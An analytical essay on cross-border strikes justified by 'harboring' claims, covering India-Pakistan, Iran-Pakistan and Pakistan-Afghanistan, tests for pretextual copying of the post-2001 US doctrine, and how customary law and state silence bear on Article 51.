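In February 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, and Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. Indian aircraft then bombed what India called the group's training camp near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. Foreign Secretary Vijay Gokhale described the strike as "non-military preemptive action", meaning that India had targeted militants preparing more attacks, not Pakistani forces. He argued that a camp able to train hundreds of fighters could not have operated without the Pakistani authorities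 knowing. India said it had killed a very large number of militants. Pakistan said the bombs had hit an empty hillside, and satellite pictures taken days later showed the main buildings still standing.

Pakistan's reply the next day is the clearest early example of an accused state making the same accusation against its accuser. Its aircraft struck across the Line of Control, and its foreign ministry said that if India could hit alleged terrorist backers without evidence, Pakistan had "reciprocal rights" against "elements that enjoy Indian patronage". Pakistan did not use those rights that day. It said it had deliberately hit a non-military target and avoided casualties. Although it rejected India's evidence, it accepted India's argument for its own future use. Pakistan also shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot, and the crisis eased after it sent him home two days later.

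The third round was much larger. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan and suspended a treaty on sharing river water until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied involvement and offered to take part in a neutral investigation, but India did not accept the offer.

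On 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. It called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had hit no military facilities. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri said Pakistan had taken no "demonstrable step" against terrorist infrastructure in the two weeks since the attack. Pakistan said the strikes had killed 31 civilians and cited Article 51 in reserving the right to respond. India had not cited Article 51 in announcing any of its three operations. Within days the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

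Two days later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would "not differentiate between the government sponsoring terrorism and the masterminds of terrorism". The wording is close to Bush's in 2001, though Bush had also included governments that merely harbor terrorists. In all three operations India had at first been careful to distinguish the militants from the Pakistani state, and Modi was announcing that it might not do so next time.

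### Iran and Pakistan, January 2024

The Baloch, a mostly Sunni people, live on both sides of the border between Iran and Pakistan, and militants from each side have taken refuge on the other. In December 2023, Jaish al-Adl, a group that fights the Iranian government, killed 11 police officers in the Iranian province on that border. On 16 January 2024, Iran fired missiles and drones at what it said were the group's bases in Panjgur, in the Pakistani province of Balochistan. Pakistan said the strike killed two children. Iran's foreign minister replied that Iran had targeted only Iranian terrorists on Pakistani soil and no citizens of "friendly and brotherly" Pakistan.

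Pakistan recalled its ambassador and, two days after the Iranian strike, retaliated near Saravan, Iran. It said it had targeted the Balochistan Liberation Army and the Balochistan Liberation Front, which fight the Pakistani state. Iranian officials said nine people had died, including women and children, all of them foreigners.

The Pakistani foreign ministry's statement contained all five parts of a harboring claim. The ministry said that militants in Iran had shed Pakistani blood and were planning large new attacks, that they had "safe havens" in "ungoverned spaces" there, and that Iran had done nothing despite receiving several dossiers of evidence from Pakistan. It called the strikes precise and said that Pakistan fully respected Iran's sovereignty. The phrase "ungoverned spaces" was tactful because it blamed Iran for lacking control over the area, not for choosing to help the militants.

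The intelligence about new attacks is unlikely to have arrived that week by coincidence. Pakistan was retaliating, and the harboring claim let it do so without attacking Iranian forces. Iran could hardly object to the principle, because it had just acted on it. The foreign ministers agreed by telephone on 19 January to reduce tensions, and the ambassadors returned to their posts within about a week. On 27 January, gunmen killed nine Pakistani workers in Saravan, but Iran's foreign minister still visited Islamabad two days later, and the two governments agreed to post liaison officers in each other's border regions.

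### Pakistan's case against the Taliban

The Pakistani Taliban, or TTP, is separate from the Afghan Taliban but fought alongside them against the United States and its Afghan allies. Pakistan sheltered Afghan Taliban leaders during that war, and Khattak's *With Billions At Stake, China Steps Up Efforts To End Pakistan-Taliban Conflict* describes Pakistan and the Taliban as allies for decades. After the Taliban returned to power in 2021, militant attacks in Pakistan increased, and Pakistan began to accuse the Afghan Taliban of sheltering the TTP, much as others had long accused Pakistan of sheltering the Afghan Taliban.

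Pakistan has strong evidence linking the TTP to Afghan territory. UN experts who monitor sanctions on the Taliban estimated in 2024 that the TTP had 6,000 to 6,500 fighters in Afghanistan, and reported that the Taliban did not regard it as a terrorist group. The Taliban government denies giving sanctuary to anyone. That denial is not credible on the available evidence, but tolerating the TTP is different from ordering its attacks.

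Open fighting began in October 2025. Explosions hit Kabul on 9 October, and Pakistan neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. Two nights later, Taliban forces attacked Pakistani border posts, saying they were retaliating for air strikes. Pakistan Today's *Pakistan rejects Afghan Taliban strike claim* (2026) gives Pakistan's account, in which the Taliban attacked without provocation and the clashes killed 23 Pakistani soldiers and more than 200 Taliban fighters and allied militants. The Taliban said they had killed 58 Pakistani soldiers. Qatar and Turkey brokered a ceasefire, but later talks failed to settle what Kabul would do about the TTP.

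### From open war to the October strikes

Afghan forces attacked Pakistani positions again on 26 February 2026, after another round of Pakistani air strikes. Pakistan bombed Kabul and other cities, and on 27 February its defense minister, Khawaja Asif, declared "open war". Pakistan's campaign, Operation Ghazab lil-Haq, targeted the Taliban's own forces, among others. The Taliban claimed that Pakistan had struck a hospital in Kabul, which Pakistan dismissed in March as a "falsehood".

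After a lull in the spring, Pakistan struck Afghanistan again on the night of 9 June. Its information minister, Attaullah Tarar, said the strikes had destroyed four militant facilities and killed 26 TTP members. The Taliban said the strikes had killed 13 civilians, 11 of them children, according to The Pioneer's *Pakistan confirms Air Strikes on alleged TTP hideouts in Afghanistan* (2026).

Later that month, militants rammed the gate of a paramilitary headquarters in Karachi and killed three of its personnel. An affiliate of a TTP splinter group claimed the attack. Pakistan bombed eastern Afghanistan the next night. Pakistan Telegraph's *Pakistani air strikes kill 36 civilians and injure 163 in Afghanistan* reports the Taliban's account that 28 of the 36 dead were villagers who had gathered to rescue survivors when aircraft bombed the same place again. Tarar said Pakistan was responding to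 several recent attacks. Pakistan was by now treating the militants' whole presence in Afghanistan as one continuing attack, so he did not need to show that anyone in those villages had planned the attack in Karachi, more than 500 miles away.

About three months of relative calm followed, ending in September when an attack in the Pakistani district of Kohat set back a new diplomatic effort (Yousaf, *The Pak-Afghan deadlock*, 2026). On 21 September, Pakistan struck eastern Afghanistan. It said it had killed 28 militants, while authorities in Kabul reported at least three civilian deaths (Deccan Chronicle, *Pakistan Says Airstrikes in Afghanistan Kill 28 Militants*, 2026). The Taliban's chief spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, said Pakistan's generals were trying to distract people from their own security failures.

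Two days later, Pakistan said it had shot down eight drones from Afghanistan and then struck ten sites used to store and launch them. Sputnik Afghanistan (2026), a Russian state outlet, reported that Mujahid said these strikes had killed four people. Tarar invoked the "sovereign right to self-defence" in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan carries out strikes on 10 Afghan sites after drone attack* (2026). He complained about terrorist sanctuaries, but now also accused the Taliban government of using its own drones to attack Pakistan.

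Pakistan's legal position was better here than in June. If the Taliban government sent the drones, Pakistan did not need the harboring doctrine, because a state is responsible for what its own forces do. Even so, eight drones that never reached their targets may not amount to an armed attack. By 25 September, when Pakistan said it had killed 13 Taliban personnel in border fighting, the conflict looked much like an ordinary war between two states.

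On 1 October, Pakistani aircraft hit the provinces of Kunar and Helmand. Al-Monitor's *Pakistani airstrikes kill 9 in Afghanistan, Taliban say* (2026) reports that Pakistan said the strikes killed 22 "terrorists", while the Taliban said they killed nine people, including women and children. According to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026), Kabul said in late October that Pakistan had carried out four drone attacks on Afghan border security installations and that Afghan forces had shelled Pakistani posts in reply.

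### Kabul's strikes on alleged Islamic State bases

The Taliban have also made harboring claims. On 19 June 2026, the Afghan defense ministry said its air force had hit Islamic State hideouts in two Pakistani provinces overnight. The Islamic State group is the Taliban's most dangerous domestic enemy and has bombed mosques, schools and ministries in Afghanistan. The ministry promised to eliminate any future threat "in its infancy" (Prokerala, *Afghanistan claims airstrikes on ISIS sites in Pakistan*, 2026). This promise goes further than the American position of 2001, which followed an attack.

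Pakistan said it had seen only one rudimentary drone, which it had shot down. Its information ministry added that the Islamic State's camps were in Afghanistan, along with those of more than two dozen other groups. Each government was accusing the other of sheltering the Islamic State.

Kabul announced a second round of strikes on 1 July. IANS's *Afghanistan claims airstrikes on ISIS-linked targets in Pakistan* (2026) reports that the defense ministry named Saranan in Balochistan, Qambar Khel in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, and Garam Chashma in Chitral as the targets. The ministry called Saranan a "coordination hub" for bombings of Afghan civilians and said the strikes had caused heavy losses among the militants and no civilian casualties, but it offered no evidence for these claims. On 29 June, the Afghan foreign ministry had summoned Pakistan's envoy and called the previous day's bombing a flagrant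 violation of international law and state sovereignty.

Pakistan and the Taliban both defend sovereignty when the other side bombs them and set it aside when they do the bombing. Neither has explained how its own case differs, except to say that its accusation is true. The Taliban probably wanted to show Afghans that they could hit back, and they borrowed Pakistan's justification for its strikes. They have very little air power, so the claim may have mattered more to them than any damage they did.

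### Why the exchange with Iran stopped

| Conflict | Whom the accusing state blamed | What it hit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 2016 | Militants, and Pakistan for breaking a promise | Sites near the Line of Control | Pakistan denied the raid |
| India–Pakistan, 2019 | Jaish-e-Mohammed, with Pakistan's knowledge | One alleged camp | Eased within days |
| Iran–Pakistan, 2024 | Exiled militants in poorly governed areas | Alleged hideouts on each side | Agreement to de-escalate after three days |
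| India–Pakistan, 2025 | Militants, and Pakistan for supporting them | Nine sites, later air bases | Ceasefire after four days |
| Pakistan–Afghanistan, since October 2025 | The TTP and the Taliban government | Alleged hideouts, border posts, sites in Kabul | No settlement by late November 2026 |

Iran and Pakistan had good reasons to stop attacking each other that were unrelated to how they worded their claims. Iran was already in a dangerous confrontation with Israel and the United States. Pakistan had an election in three weeks and hostile relations with two other neighbors. Both governments were fighting Baloch militants and neither wanted them to win, so each could help the other without giving up much. Posting liaison officers was a modest step, but it let both governments claim an achievement.

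Pakistan wants much more from the Taliban than it wanted from Iran. The Taliban would have to turn on TTP fighters who fought beside them for years, and if they tried, some of those fighters might join the Islamic State. The TTP and its offshoots also attack so often that Pakistan's government rarely goes long without facing new demands to retaliate, whereas Iran and Pakistan had time to make peace.

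Pakistan's claim that the Taliban harbor the TTP has probably made the Afghan conflict harder to end, though it did not cause it. Pakistan would have wanted to stop the TTP's attacks whatever it called the Taliban's role in them. It says it will keep up the pressure until the Taliban take "verifiable" action against the group. Even a Taliban government that tried to stop the TTP would not prevent every attack, and Pakistan can treat each one as proof of bad faith. In 2024 neither Iran nor Pakistan had made peace conditional on an end to all attacks, which is why the killing of nine workers in Saravan did not restart the strikes.

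India's case is a reason not to make too much of this. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring terrorism, a graver charge than Pakistan had made against Iran, and the fighting in May 2025 still ended in four days. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and the United States pressed them to stop. Fear of a larger war can evidently end fighting even when the accusation still stands. Pakistan has much less to fear from the Taliban, who cannot do comparable damage to its cities.

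The calm that began in July 2026 is harder to interpret, but Chinese mediation and some steps the Taliban had taken against the TTP seem a likelier explanation than Kabul's claimed retaliation. Pakistan said in early September that those steps had had limited effect (Rahmati 2026, *Pakistan Welcomes China’s Mediation but Says More Action Needed to Curb TTP*). The calm started just after Kabul said it had struck Pakistan, so perhaps the Taliban, like Pakistan in 2024, felt they had retaliated and could stop. But Kabul had made the same kind of claim on 19 June, and Pakistan bombed Afghanistan nine days later.

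Washington has since offered to mediate. *Pakistan welcomes US mediation, urges Afghan Taliban to address security concerns* (Dunya News, 2026) reported that on 1 November Pakistan welcomed the offer but repeated that talks would require a clear Taliban commitment to act against the militants. Three weeks later, Pakistani sources denied that the two sides were meeting in Doha but confirmed that the Taliban had detained some TTP members, *Taliban feel weight of Pakistan's pressure* (Yousaf, 2026) reported. One source said the arrests might be "just an eyewash" and that Pakistan wanted the Taliban to treat the TTP as they treat their other opponents. Pakistan has not specified how many arrests would be enough, and another large attack could easily lead it to dismiss those already made.

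## How to tell whether a state copied the doctrine or used it as a pretext

Pakistan and the Taliban bomb each other's territory and give the same reason for it, and the reason sounds much like Bush's in 2001. It is tempting to conclude that both copied Washington, and that fewer bombs would have fallen if Washington had never announced the harboring doctrine. The resemblance doesn't show either of these things. People who say that a state copied the United States often run three questions together:

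1. Were the facts it alleged true?
2. Did it borrow its wording from Washington?
3. Did the doctrine change what it did?

A government that borrows another state's wording to explain a strike may be telling the truth, even if it would have carried out the strike anyway, and a government that uses its own wording may be lying.

Opportunistic copying means adopting another state's justification to make it easier to do something one already wanted to do. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the state's actual reason for acting, whether or not the facts it cites are true.

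### Five tests

Only outside evidence, such as border monitors' reports or an inspection of the camp, can settle whether the alleged facts were true. Five tests are useful for answering the other two questions and for spotting a pretext.

**Timing.** A state that first makes a harboring claim soon after September 2001, or on an anniversary of the attacks, probably has the American example in mind. But the timing can also depend on when an enemy attacks. Israel struck Syria in 2003 within a day of the Haifa bombing, and the bombing explains the date better than any doctrine does.

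Shared phrases such as "safe haven" are weak evidence that a state copied the United States, because Resolution 1373 uses them and any diplomat who cites it will repeat them. An explicit comparison to American actions is better evidence. Netanyahu made one in 2025 when he said Israel had done what America did, though this shows only what he thought would persuade people after the strike.

If a state was already striking its neighbors for sheltering armed groups before 2001, the doctrine cannot have given it the idea.

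One test is whether the host state could have met the accusing state's demands. A government that mainly wants a group gone will usually ask for something the host state can deliver, and will stop once it gets it. An impossible demand suggests that the accusing state expects a refusal and may want one. If the accusing state made no demand, its motive is harder to judge, because a demand can warn the target and let it escape.

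If a state says its aim is to stop a group, its bombs should fall on the group or on things the group uses.

Timing and shared phrases help to show that a state borrowed the doctrine, and the state's conduct before 2001 helps to show whether the doctrine changed its behavior. Unreasonable demands and targets that don't fit the doctrine are the best signs of a pretext.

### What it would mean for the doctrine to have an effect

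The doctrine's effect on a state is the difference between two chances:

*effect = chance of a strike with the doctrine − chance of a strike without it*

Suppose a government responding to a provocation had an 80 percent chance of striking its neighbor, and would have had a 70 percent chance after the same provocation if Washington had never announced the doctrine. The doctrine then raised the chance of a strike by ten percentage points, even if the government repeats Bush's words in every speech.

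Whether a state copied the doctrine or used it as a pretext depends on what it would have done without the doctrine. Nobody can observe that, because every government since September 2001 has acted in a world where the doctrine exists. The obvious way for historians to estimate it is to look at what the state did before 2001. This comparison is imperfect because much else changed too: the Security Council passed Resolution 1373, armed drones became common, and some groups moved or grew stronger. If a state struck more often after 2001, the doctrine may account for only part of the increase, or none of it.

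A state's earlier practice limits how much the doctrine could have influenced its decision to strike. If the state would have struck nine times out of ten anyway, the doctrine can have raised the chance of a strike by at most ten percentage points.

The doctrine can also make strikes less likely, because a host state that expels a group out of fear removes the reason for a strike. Steinberg, O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) noted in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, that most of the states Washington called rogues were reducing their active support for terrorism, perhaps partly because of Bush's threats.

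### What states were already doing before 2001

Israel is the best-documented case of an old practice, which the international lawyer Christian Tams traces in *Making Sense of the ‘Armed Attack’ Requirement* (2019). From 1948 Israel claimed self-defense when it attacked Palestinian fighters based in Arab countries, and at first it stressed that the host governments were cooperating with them. During the 1970s it gradually broadened its claim to cover force against any host state "either unwilling or unable" to prevent cross-border attacks. It invaded Lebanon in 1978 and again in 1982 to fight the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Gillerman was using an argument about thirty years old when he complained in 2006 of Lebanon's "ineptitude and inaction".

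Even Israel's strike on Qatar had a precedent. In 1985 Israel bombed the PLO's headquarters in Tunisia, a distant Arab country, and the Security Council condemned the raid as "armed aggression".

Turkey sent troops into northern Iraq in 1983 and 1984 against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a Kurdish armed group, and accused Iraq of serving as the group's sanctuary. It attacked PKK bases there repeatedly from the 1990s, as the Iraqi government lost control of the north, and sent in several thousand troops in 2008. Tams calls Turkey's early justification "elusive" and finds it remained less outspoken than Israel. Turkey evidently didn't need a well-developed doctrine to keep crossing the border. Its operations also became more frequent about a decade before 2001, and Iraq's weakness is a much more likely cause than any US statements.

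Other governments had made similar claims even earlier. In the first years of the Kashmir conflict, India said that Pakistan's support for armed bands entitled Indian forces to cross Pakistani territory. France raided Tunisia in the late 1950s because Algerian rebels were operating from there. In the 1980s the United States asserted a right to use force against countries that "support, train, or harbour" terrorists, a position known as the Shultz doctrine after Secretary of State George Shultz. Bush was therefore reviving an American position in 2001. Israel had already taken much the same position in the 1970s, so the United States may have borrowed partly from Israel.

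The cases of Israel and Turkey suggest that some states were already using force against non-state groups abroad and adopted new language to describe it. Tams counts around 25 states that have used such force since the end of the Cold War, or firmly claimed the right to, and he describes the change as gradual.

But new wording can matter. During the Cold War, some of the most prominent governments making these claims were South Africa, Rhodesia and Portugal, which were defending apartheid, white minority rule and colonial rule. After 2001, a government could cite the United States and a war that most of the world had accepted. The doctrine could therefore encourage a government to carry out a strike it had long wanted, because the strike would be easier to defend.

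### Reinold and Becker Lorca on where the argument came from

Reinold (2011), in *State Weakness, Irregular Warfare, and the Right to Self-Defense Post-9/11*, puts more weight on the years after the attacks. She reviews practice in that period, including Russia's threat to Georgia and Israel's war in Lebanon. She concludes that governments supported a broader right of self-defense with the idea that a sovereign state is responsible for controlling its territory effectively, so that others do not suffer from what happens there.

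If Reinold is right, asking only whether a state copied Washington is too simple. A government or a critic of the United States could rely on this idea without having Bush's speeches in mind. The idea also fits weak host states better than the American doctrine does, since that doctrine was aimed at the Taliban, whose fault was giving permission rather than losing control.

Becker Lorca (2013), in *Rules for the "Global War on Terror"*, traces the "unable or unwilling" test to the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when powerful states used it to justify intervening where a local government had failed to protect foreigners or their property. He cites Edwin Borchard, an American scholar who wrote in 1919 that states had sometimes held a government liable merely because it could not prevent an injury. They did this almost exclusively to weaker countries. Becker Lorca sees the modern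 test as an attempt to revive that practice. On this account, the United States was itself reusing an old justification after 2001.

Becker Lorca sorts host states into three types:

- A **harboring state**, such as Taliban Afghanistan, lets the group stay by invitation or mutual understanding.
- A **cohabitant state**, such as Yemen or Pakistan, has only partial control of its territory, or is reluctant to act against the group.
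- An **innocent state** controls its territory and has done what international law asks of it. His example is Germany, where some of the September 11 hijackers had lived.

He would allow force in a harboring state after an armed attack and forbid it in an innocent one. For cohabitant states that neither consent nor object, he proposes that the law presume consent but attach conditions. The two states and the local communities would share decisions about targets, and the intervening state would pay for any damage it caused. A government using a harboring claim as a pretext would presumably dislike those conditions, because it could no longer choose its targets alone.

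He admits that the types are partly political. He writes that Germany counts as innocent less because it controls everything on its soil than because it is strong enough to deter anyone from considering intervention. Russia's behavior fits this remark. It threatened to strike Georgia over Chechen fighters, but sent Britain extradition requests for a Chechen separatist it accused of terrorism. Some of the difference is reasonable, since an exile in London is less dangerous than an armed band near the border. But if a state punishes a weak country for something it overlooks in a strong one, the host country's fault cannot fully explain the punishment.

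### The tests applied to four accusing states

| | Russia and Georgia, 2002 | Israel and Syria, Lebanon, Qatar | Colombia and Ecuador, 2008 | Pakistan and Afghanistan, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Were the facts true?** | Fighters had used the gorge; little evidence of serious raids from it | Groups or leaders were present; the host's fault varied greatly | The camp was real; Ecuador's complicity unproven | TTP fighters are there; Taliban control of their attacks unproven |
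| **Timing** | First anniversary of 11 September | Soon after attacks on Israelis | When an informant located Reyes | Usually after militant attacks |
| **Shared phrases** | Strong | Strong in 2003 and 2025, weak in 2006 | Some, but after the raid | Some, with several possible sources |
| **Same conduct before 2001** | Sought a joint operation in Georgia from 1999 | Yes, for decades | No known equivalent | No useful comparison |
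| **Demands the host could meet** | Some | Hard for Lebanon; Qatar could have complied, but Israel apparently never asked | Earlier alerts, but none about this camp | Arrests, but not an end to all attacks |
| **Targets that fit the aim** | The proposed ones did | Doubtful in Syria, partly in Lebanon, yes in Qatar | Yes | Less so as the war widened |
| **Likely effect of the doctrine** | Small on strikes, larger on the threat | Small | Probably small | Unclear |

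Russia borrowed the doctrine most openly. Reinold cites a New York Times report headlined "Echoing Bush, Putin Asks U.N. to Back Georgia Attack". If Moscow had thought the American example would excuse bombing Georgia, it could have admitted that summer's air raids and defended them, but it didn't. The doctrine probably helped Putin more in justifying his threat to attack, which he could now present as part of a common struggle against terrorism.

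Russia most likely had a genuine grievance against Georgia and used it to get other things as well. Putin's demand for unnamed September 11 suspects looks like a pretext, because it was impossible to meet and had little to do with Russia's security. Russia had also wanted its own forces in the gorge since before 2001. But the fighters were a real danger, as the battle at Galashki soon proved, and Russia's threat receded once Georgia had handed over prisoners and agreed to border cooperation. A government that only wanted an excuse to bomb would not have settled for that.

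A true allegation can also be a pretext for only part of an operation. Hezbollah's 2006 raid explains why Israel bombed Hezbollah's rockets. But to the extent that Israel bombed infrastructure to pressure the Lebanese government, self-defense against Hezbollah was a pretext.

Colombia had a real grievance, though it borrowed the doctrine's language. The long war with the FARC and the earlier attempts to strike Reyes are enough to explain why Colombia bombed his camp. Its ambassador invoked Resolution 1373 at the OAS three days after the bombing, too late to have influenced the decision.

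Colombian leaders could still have expected before the strike that the United States would defend them. Becker Lorca notes that Colombia had informal American support and a military cooperation agreement with the United States. But a state that strikes because a more powerful state supports it is not necessarily following that state's doctrine, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell the two motives apart.

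Pakistan is the hardest of the four to judge. The TTP was founded only in 2007, and Pakistan supported the Afghan Taliban before 2001, so its earlier practice doesn't show what it would have done without the doctrine. The TTP's attacks are frequent and deadly enough to explain strikes on the group's hideouts. Pakistan's wording could come from the United States, which had used similar arguments to justify force on Pakistani soil, or equally from India. Pakistan's 2019 claim to "reciprocal rights" is stronger evidence that it copied India than any of its statements are that it copied the United States.

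### The warnings of 2002 and 2003

Several writers warned early on that other states would copy the United States, but most were worried about preemption rather than the harboring doctrine. The Bush administration endorsed preemption in its September 2002 National Security Strategy. Steinberg and colleagues explain that the strategy stretched the word to cover preventive war, in which no attack is imminent.

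Harboring concerns whom a state may hold responsible, while preemption concerns how early it may strike. *The New Bush Doctrine*, an article in The Nation, accepts that the war in Afghanistan, as a response to September 11, was essentially "reactive, not anticipatory" and bent international law without breaking it, but argues that preemption would set "a terrible precedent". A state can combine the two, as the Taliban did in June 2026 when they struck Pakistan and promised to destroy threats in their infancy.

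In its strategy, the administration warned other nations not to "use preemption as a pretext for aggression". The historian Bruce Cumings replied that this logic would fail a freshman class because it let the United States do what it forbade to others, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Debating Preemptive War*. A November 2002 article from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, named the India-Pakistan border as the most obvious place where another state might act preemptively.

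The Brookings brief gave the most careful version of the warning. It said countries already close to war might use the doctrine "to justify an action they already wished to take", which is opportunistic copying. It did not predict that any country would suddenly start a war because Washington had supplied an excuse. It added that the United States would find it harder to urge restraint on others, so the doctrine could make a strike more likely even if the attacker never mentioned it.

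Russia's threat against Georgia, one of the brief's examples, is a poor example of copying the new strategy, because Putin made the threat on 11 September 2002, nine days before the strategy came out. Bush had already spoken of preemption at West Point that June, so Putin could have had that speech in mind. But he justified the threat by citing Georgia's failure to stop terrorists on its soil, which made it mainly a harboring claim.

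Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, was more sympathetic to the administration. In Fox News' *Henry Kissinger On the Record* (2002), he said that the idea of striking preemptively had "sort of an ominous tone" but that the right of self-defense had always existed. In his 2006 Washington Post essay, *The Rules on Preventive Force*, he warned that if each nation defined its preemptive rights for itself, the result would be "international chaos, not order". He thought some preventive force might be necessary and wanted the major powers to agree on principles for it.

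Indian ministers soon claimed the right that had worried these writers. In early April 2003, two weeks into the American invasion of Iraq, Foreign Minister Yashwant Sinha said India had "a much better case" for preemptive action against Pakistan than Washington had in Iraq. According to Dawn, Pakistan's foreign minister, Khurshid Kasuri, answered that his country would meet any "misadventure" with full force. Within days, the State Department said India must not use the Iraq war as a pretext for attacking Pakistan.

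Sinha continued anyway, telling parliament on 9 April that Pakistan was a "fitter case" if the criteria were weapons of mass destruction, the export of terrorism and a lack of democracy. Rediff's *Pakistan a fit case for pre-emptive strike* (2003) reported that Defence Minister George Fernandes agreed two days later. US Secretary of State Colin Powell saw no "direct parallel" between Iraq and Pakistan, according to Dawn's *Powell rejects Sinha's remarks* (2003).

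Only the terrorism charge belongs in a harboring claim. Sinha took the other two from the American case against Iraq, and the first was an odd charge for India to make, since it had nuclear weapons itself. It is also unclear how serious he was. Dawn reported that in another interview that week, when discussing American action against Pakistan, he conceded that India could not ask someone to attack another country.

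India did not attack. It had also held back in 2002. Steinberg and colleagues judged that it was poised to strike then, and that American pressure and late caution on both sides narrowly averted war. Both times India had a grievance and an American precedent to cite, so these were evidently not enough to make it attack. India called its 2019 bombing of the Balakot area "preemptive", but that was sixteen years after Sinha's remarks, and the Pulwama attack explains the decision much better than a doctrine India had been able to cite all along.

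## How other governments respond and whether the claim has become law

When Indian ministers claimed a right to strike Pakistan in 2003, the United States objected within days. Such replies can affect later disputes, because a government that attacks its neighbor and gives a legal reason is also proposing a rule for other states. If enough governments adopt or accept the rule, a later accuser can cite it as law, and the host state will find it harder to object.

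### How a repeated claim can change the law

Customary law grows out of what states do and what they believe the law allows. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has set out how to tell when a custom exists. Its conclusions appear in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the International Law Commission on the work of its seventieth session* (2018). Applied to force against a group on foreign soil, they describe roughly this process:

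1. A state strikes the group without the host state's consent and claims a right to do so. Words count as practice too, so the Article 51 letter matters as well as the bombs.
2. Other states do the same, until the practice is widespread, representative and consistent. It need not last for any particular time.
3. They act in the belief that the law gives them this right. Lawyers call the belief *opinio juris*, and without it a practice is only a habit.
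4. The remaining states accept the claim, protest or say nothing. A failure to react over time can be evidence of acceptance, but only if those states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it.

A rule formed in this way does not bind a state that objected clearly while it was forming and has kept objecting.

Because of the third step, counting strikes can't settle the question. Colombia bombed a camp in Ecuador, but then declined to plead self-defense, apologized and promised not to do it again. Its raid is therefore better evidence for the old rule than for a new one. Deeks lists Russia among the states that accept the unwilling-or-unable test because it used force in Georgia in 2002. But Russia denied those air raids, so the evidence of what it thought it could lawfully do is Putin's threat, not the raids.

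Article 51 is harder to change than most customary law because it is part of a treaty. In *State silence in international law*, a talk to European governments' legal advisers, Azaria (2026) explains that states can reinterpret the UN Charter through practice only if all UN members agree, though silence can sometimes count as agreement. She also regards the ban on force as a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that states may not depart from even by treaty. Such a norm can change only if the international community as a whole recognizes the change.

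### Why silence is hard to read

Most governments say nothing about most strikes. If their silence meant consent, a few active states could change the law for everyone.

Azaria argues that silence has no legal meaning by itself. It can be read as acceptance only if another state made a definite and consistent legal claim, the claim affected the silent state's rights, and the silent state knew of it and had reasonable time to object. Knowledge is hard to show for states outside the Security Council. Council members can see an Article 51 letter as soon as it arrives, but Azaria thinks one can presume that other UN members know of it only once the UN Secretariat has published it in its record of the Council's practice.

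Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) similarly conclude in *Quantum of Silence* that no amount of silence has clear legal force. They also note that scholars who rely on silence usually do so to support wider rights to use force.

Even a well-informed government may not know which legal claim it would be accepting by staying silent. When the United States and its partners bombed the Islamic State group in Syria, they gave different legal reasons. The United States, Canada and Australia argued that Syria was unwilling or unable to stop the group. Germany and Belgium argued that Syria had lost effective control of the territory the group held. Britain at first wrote that it was helping to defend Iraq. A government that said nothing about the bombing cannot have endorsed all of these reasons, and nobody can tell which one it preferred.

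Governments may also stay silent for non-legal reasons, such as having a small legal staff or wanting to stay on good terms with the attacker. Azaria's project has been asking government legal advisers about this anonymously, and they disagree about whether a state that is neither attacker nor victim is expected to respond. Azaria adds that international courts have rarely excused silence for non-legal reasons, so a government that stays silent to preserve good relations takes some legal risk.

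### Counting the supporters

In October 2016, Chachko and Deeks, in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, surveyed governments' positions on the test. Brunnée and Toope report the results:

- Ten states explicitly endorsed it: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel.
- Belgium, Iran and South Africa endorsed it implicitly.
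- Nine states were ambiguous.
- Cuba, Ecuador, Syria and Venezuela objected.

That makes 26 of the 193 UN members. Russia, Israel and Turkey, three of the ten explicit supporters, have all used or threatened force against groups in neighboring countries, and so has Iran. Their support is sincere in that they want the right for themselves, but Russia and Iran both objected when the United States used force in Syria. These two states' practice varies a good deal, and the International Law Commission advises giving less weight to a state's practice when it varies.

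Brunnée and Toope think the survey overstates support. They argue that Germany and Belgium proposed a narrower rule, limited to territory a group has taken from the host state and tied to a Security Council resolution confirming the group's control. Britain's prime minister used the phrase "unwilling or unable" in public, but his government did not use it in any of its three letters to the Council. The Czech government said it was uncertain whether the test was part of customary law. Brunnée and Toope also count Canada as doubtful because it stopped its air strikes in 2016, but this is a weak reason because a state can stop bombing without changing its mind about the law. They count only five states that support the test, including Britain, whose support they consider ambiguous.

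A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, adds that Chachko and Deeks count the US position on Afghanistan in 2001 as support for the test, although the US letter relied on the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda.

Brunnée and Toope give considerable weight to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing states. It declared in 2016 that Article 51 is "restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". The declaration is less decisive than it looks, because it does not mention the test and because India, Iran and Pakistan all belong to the movement.

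Better evidence came from an informal Security Council meeting that Mexico convened on the subject on 24 February 2021, where governments could state their view of the law without judging a particular strike. Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) sorts the 34 participants by what they said about using force against a group in a country that has not consented.

| Position in 2021 | States |
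|---|---|
| Never lawful without the host state's consent | Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka |
| Lawful if the host state has completely lost control of the area | Austria |
| A broad right of self-defense | Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, Britain, the United States |
| Unclear | France, India, Norway, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, St. Vincent and the Grenadines |
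| No clear answer to the question | 13 others, including Ecuador, Georgia, Iran and Syria |

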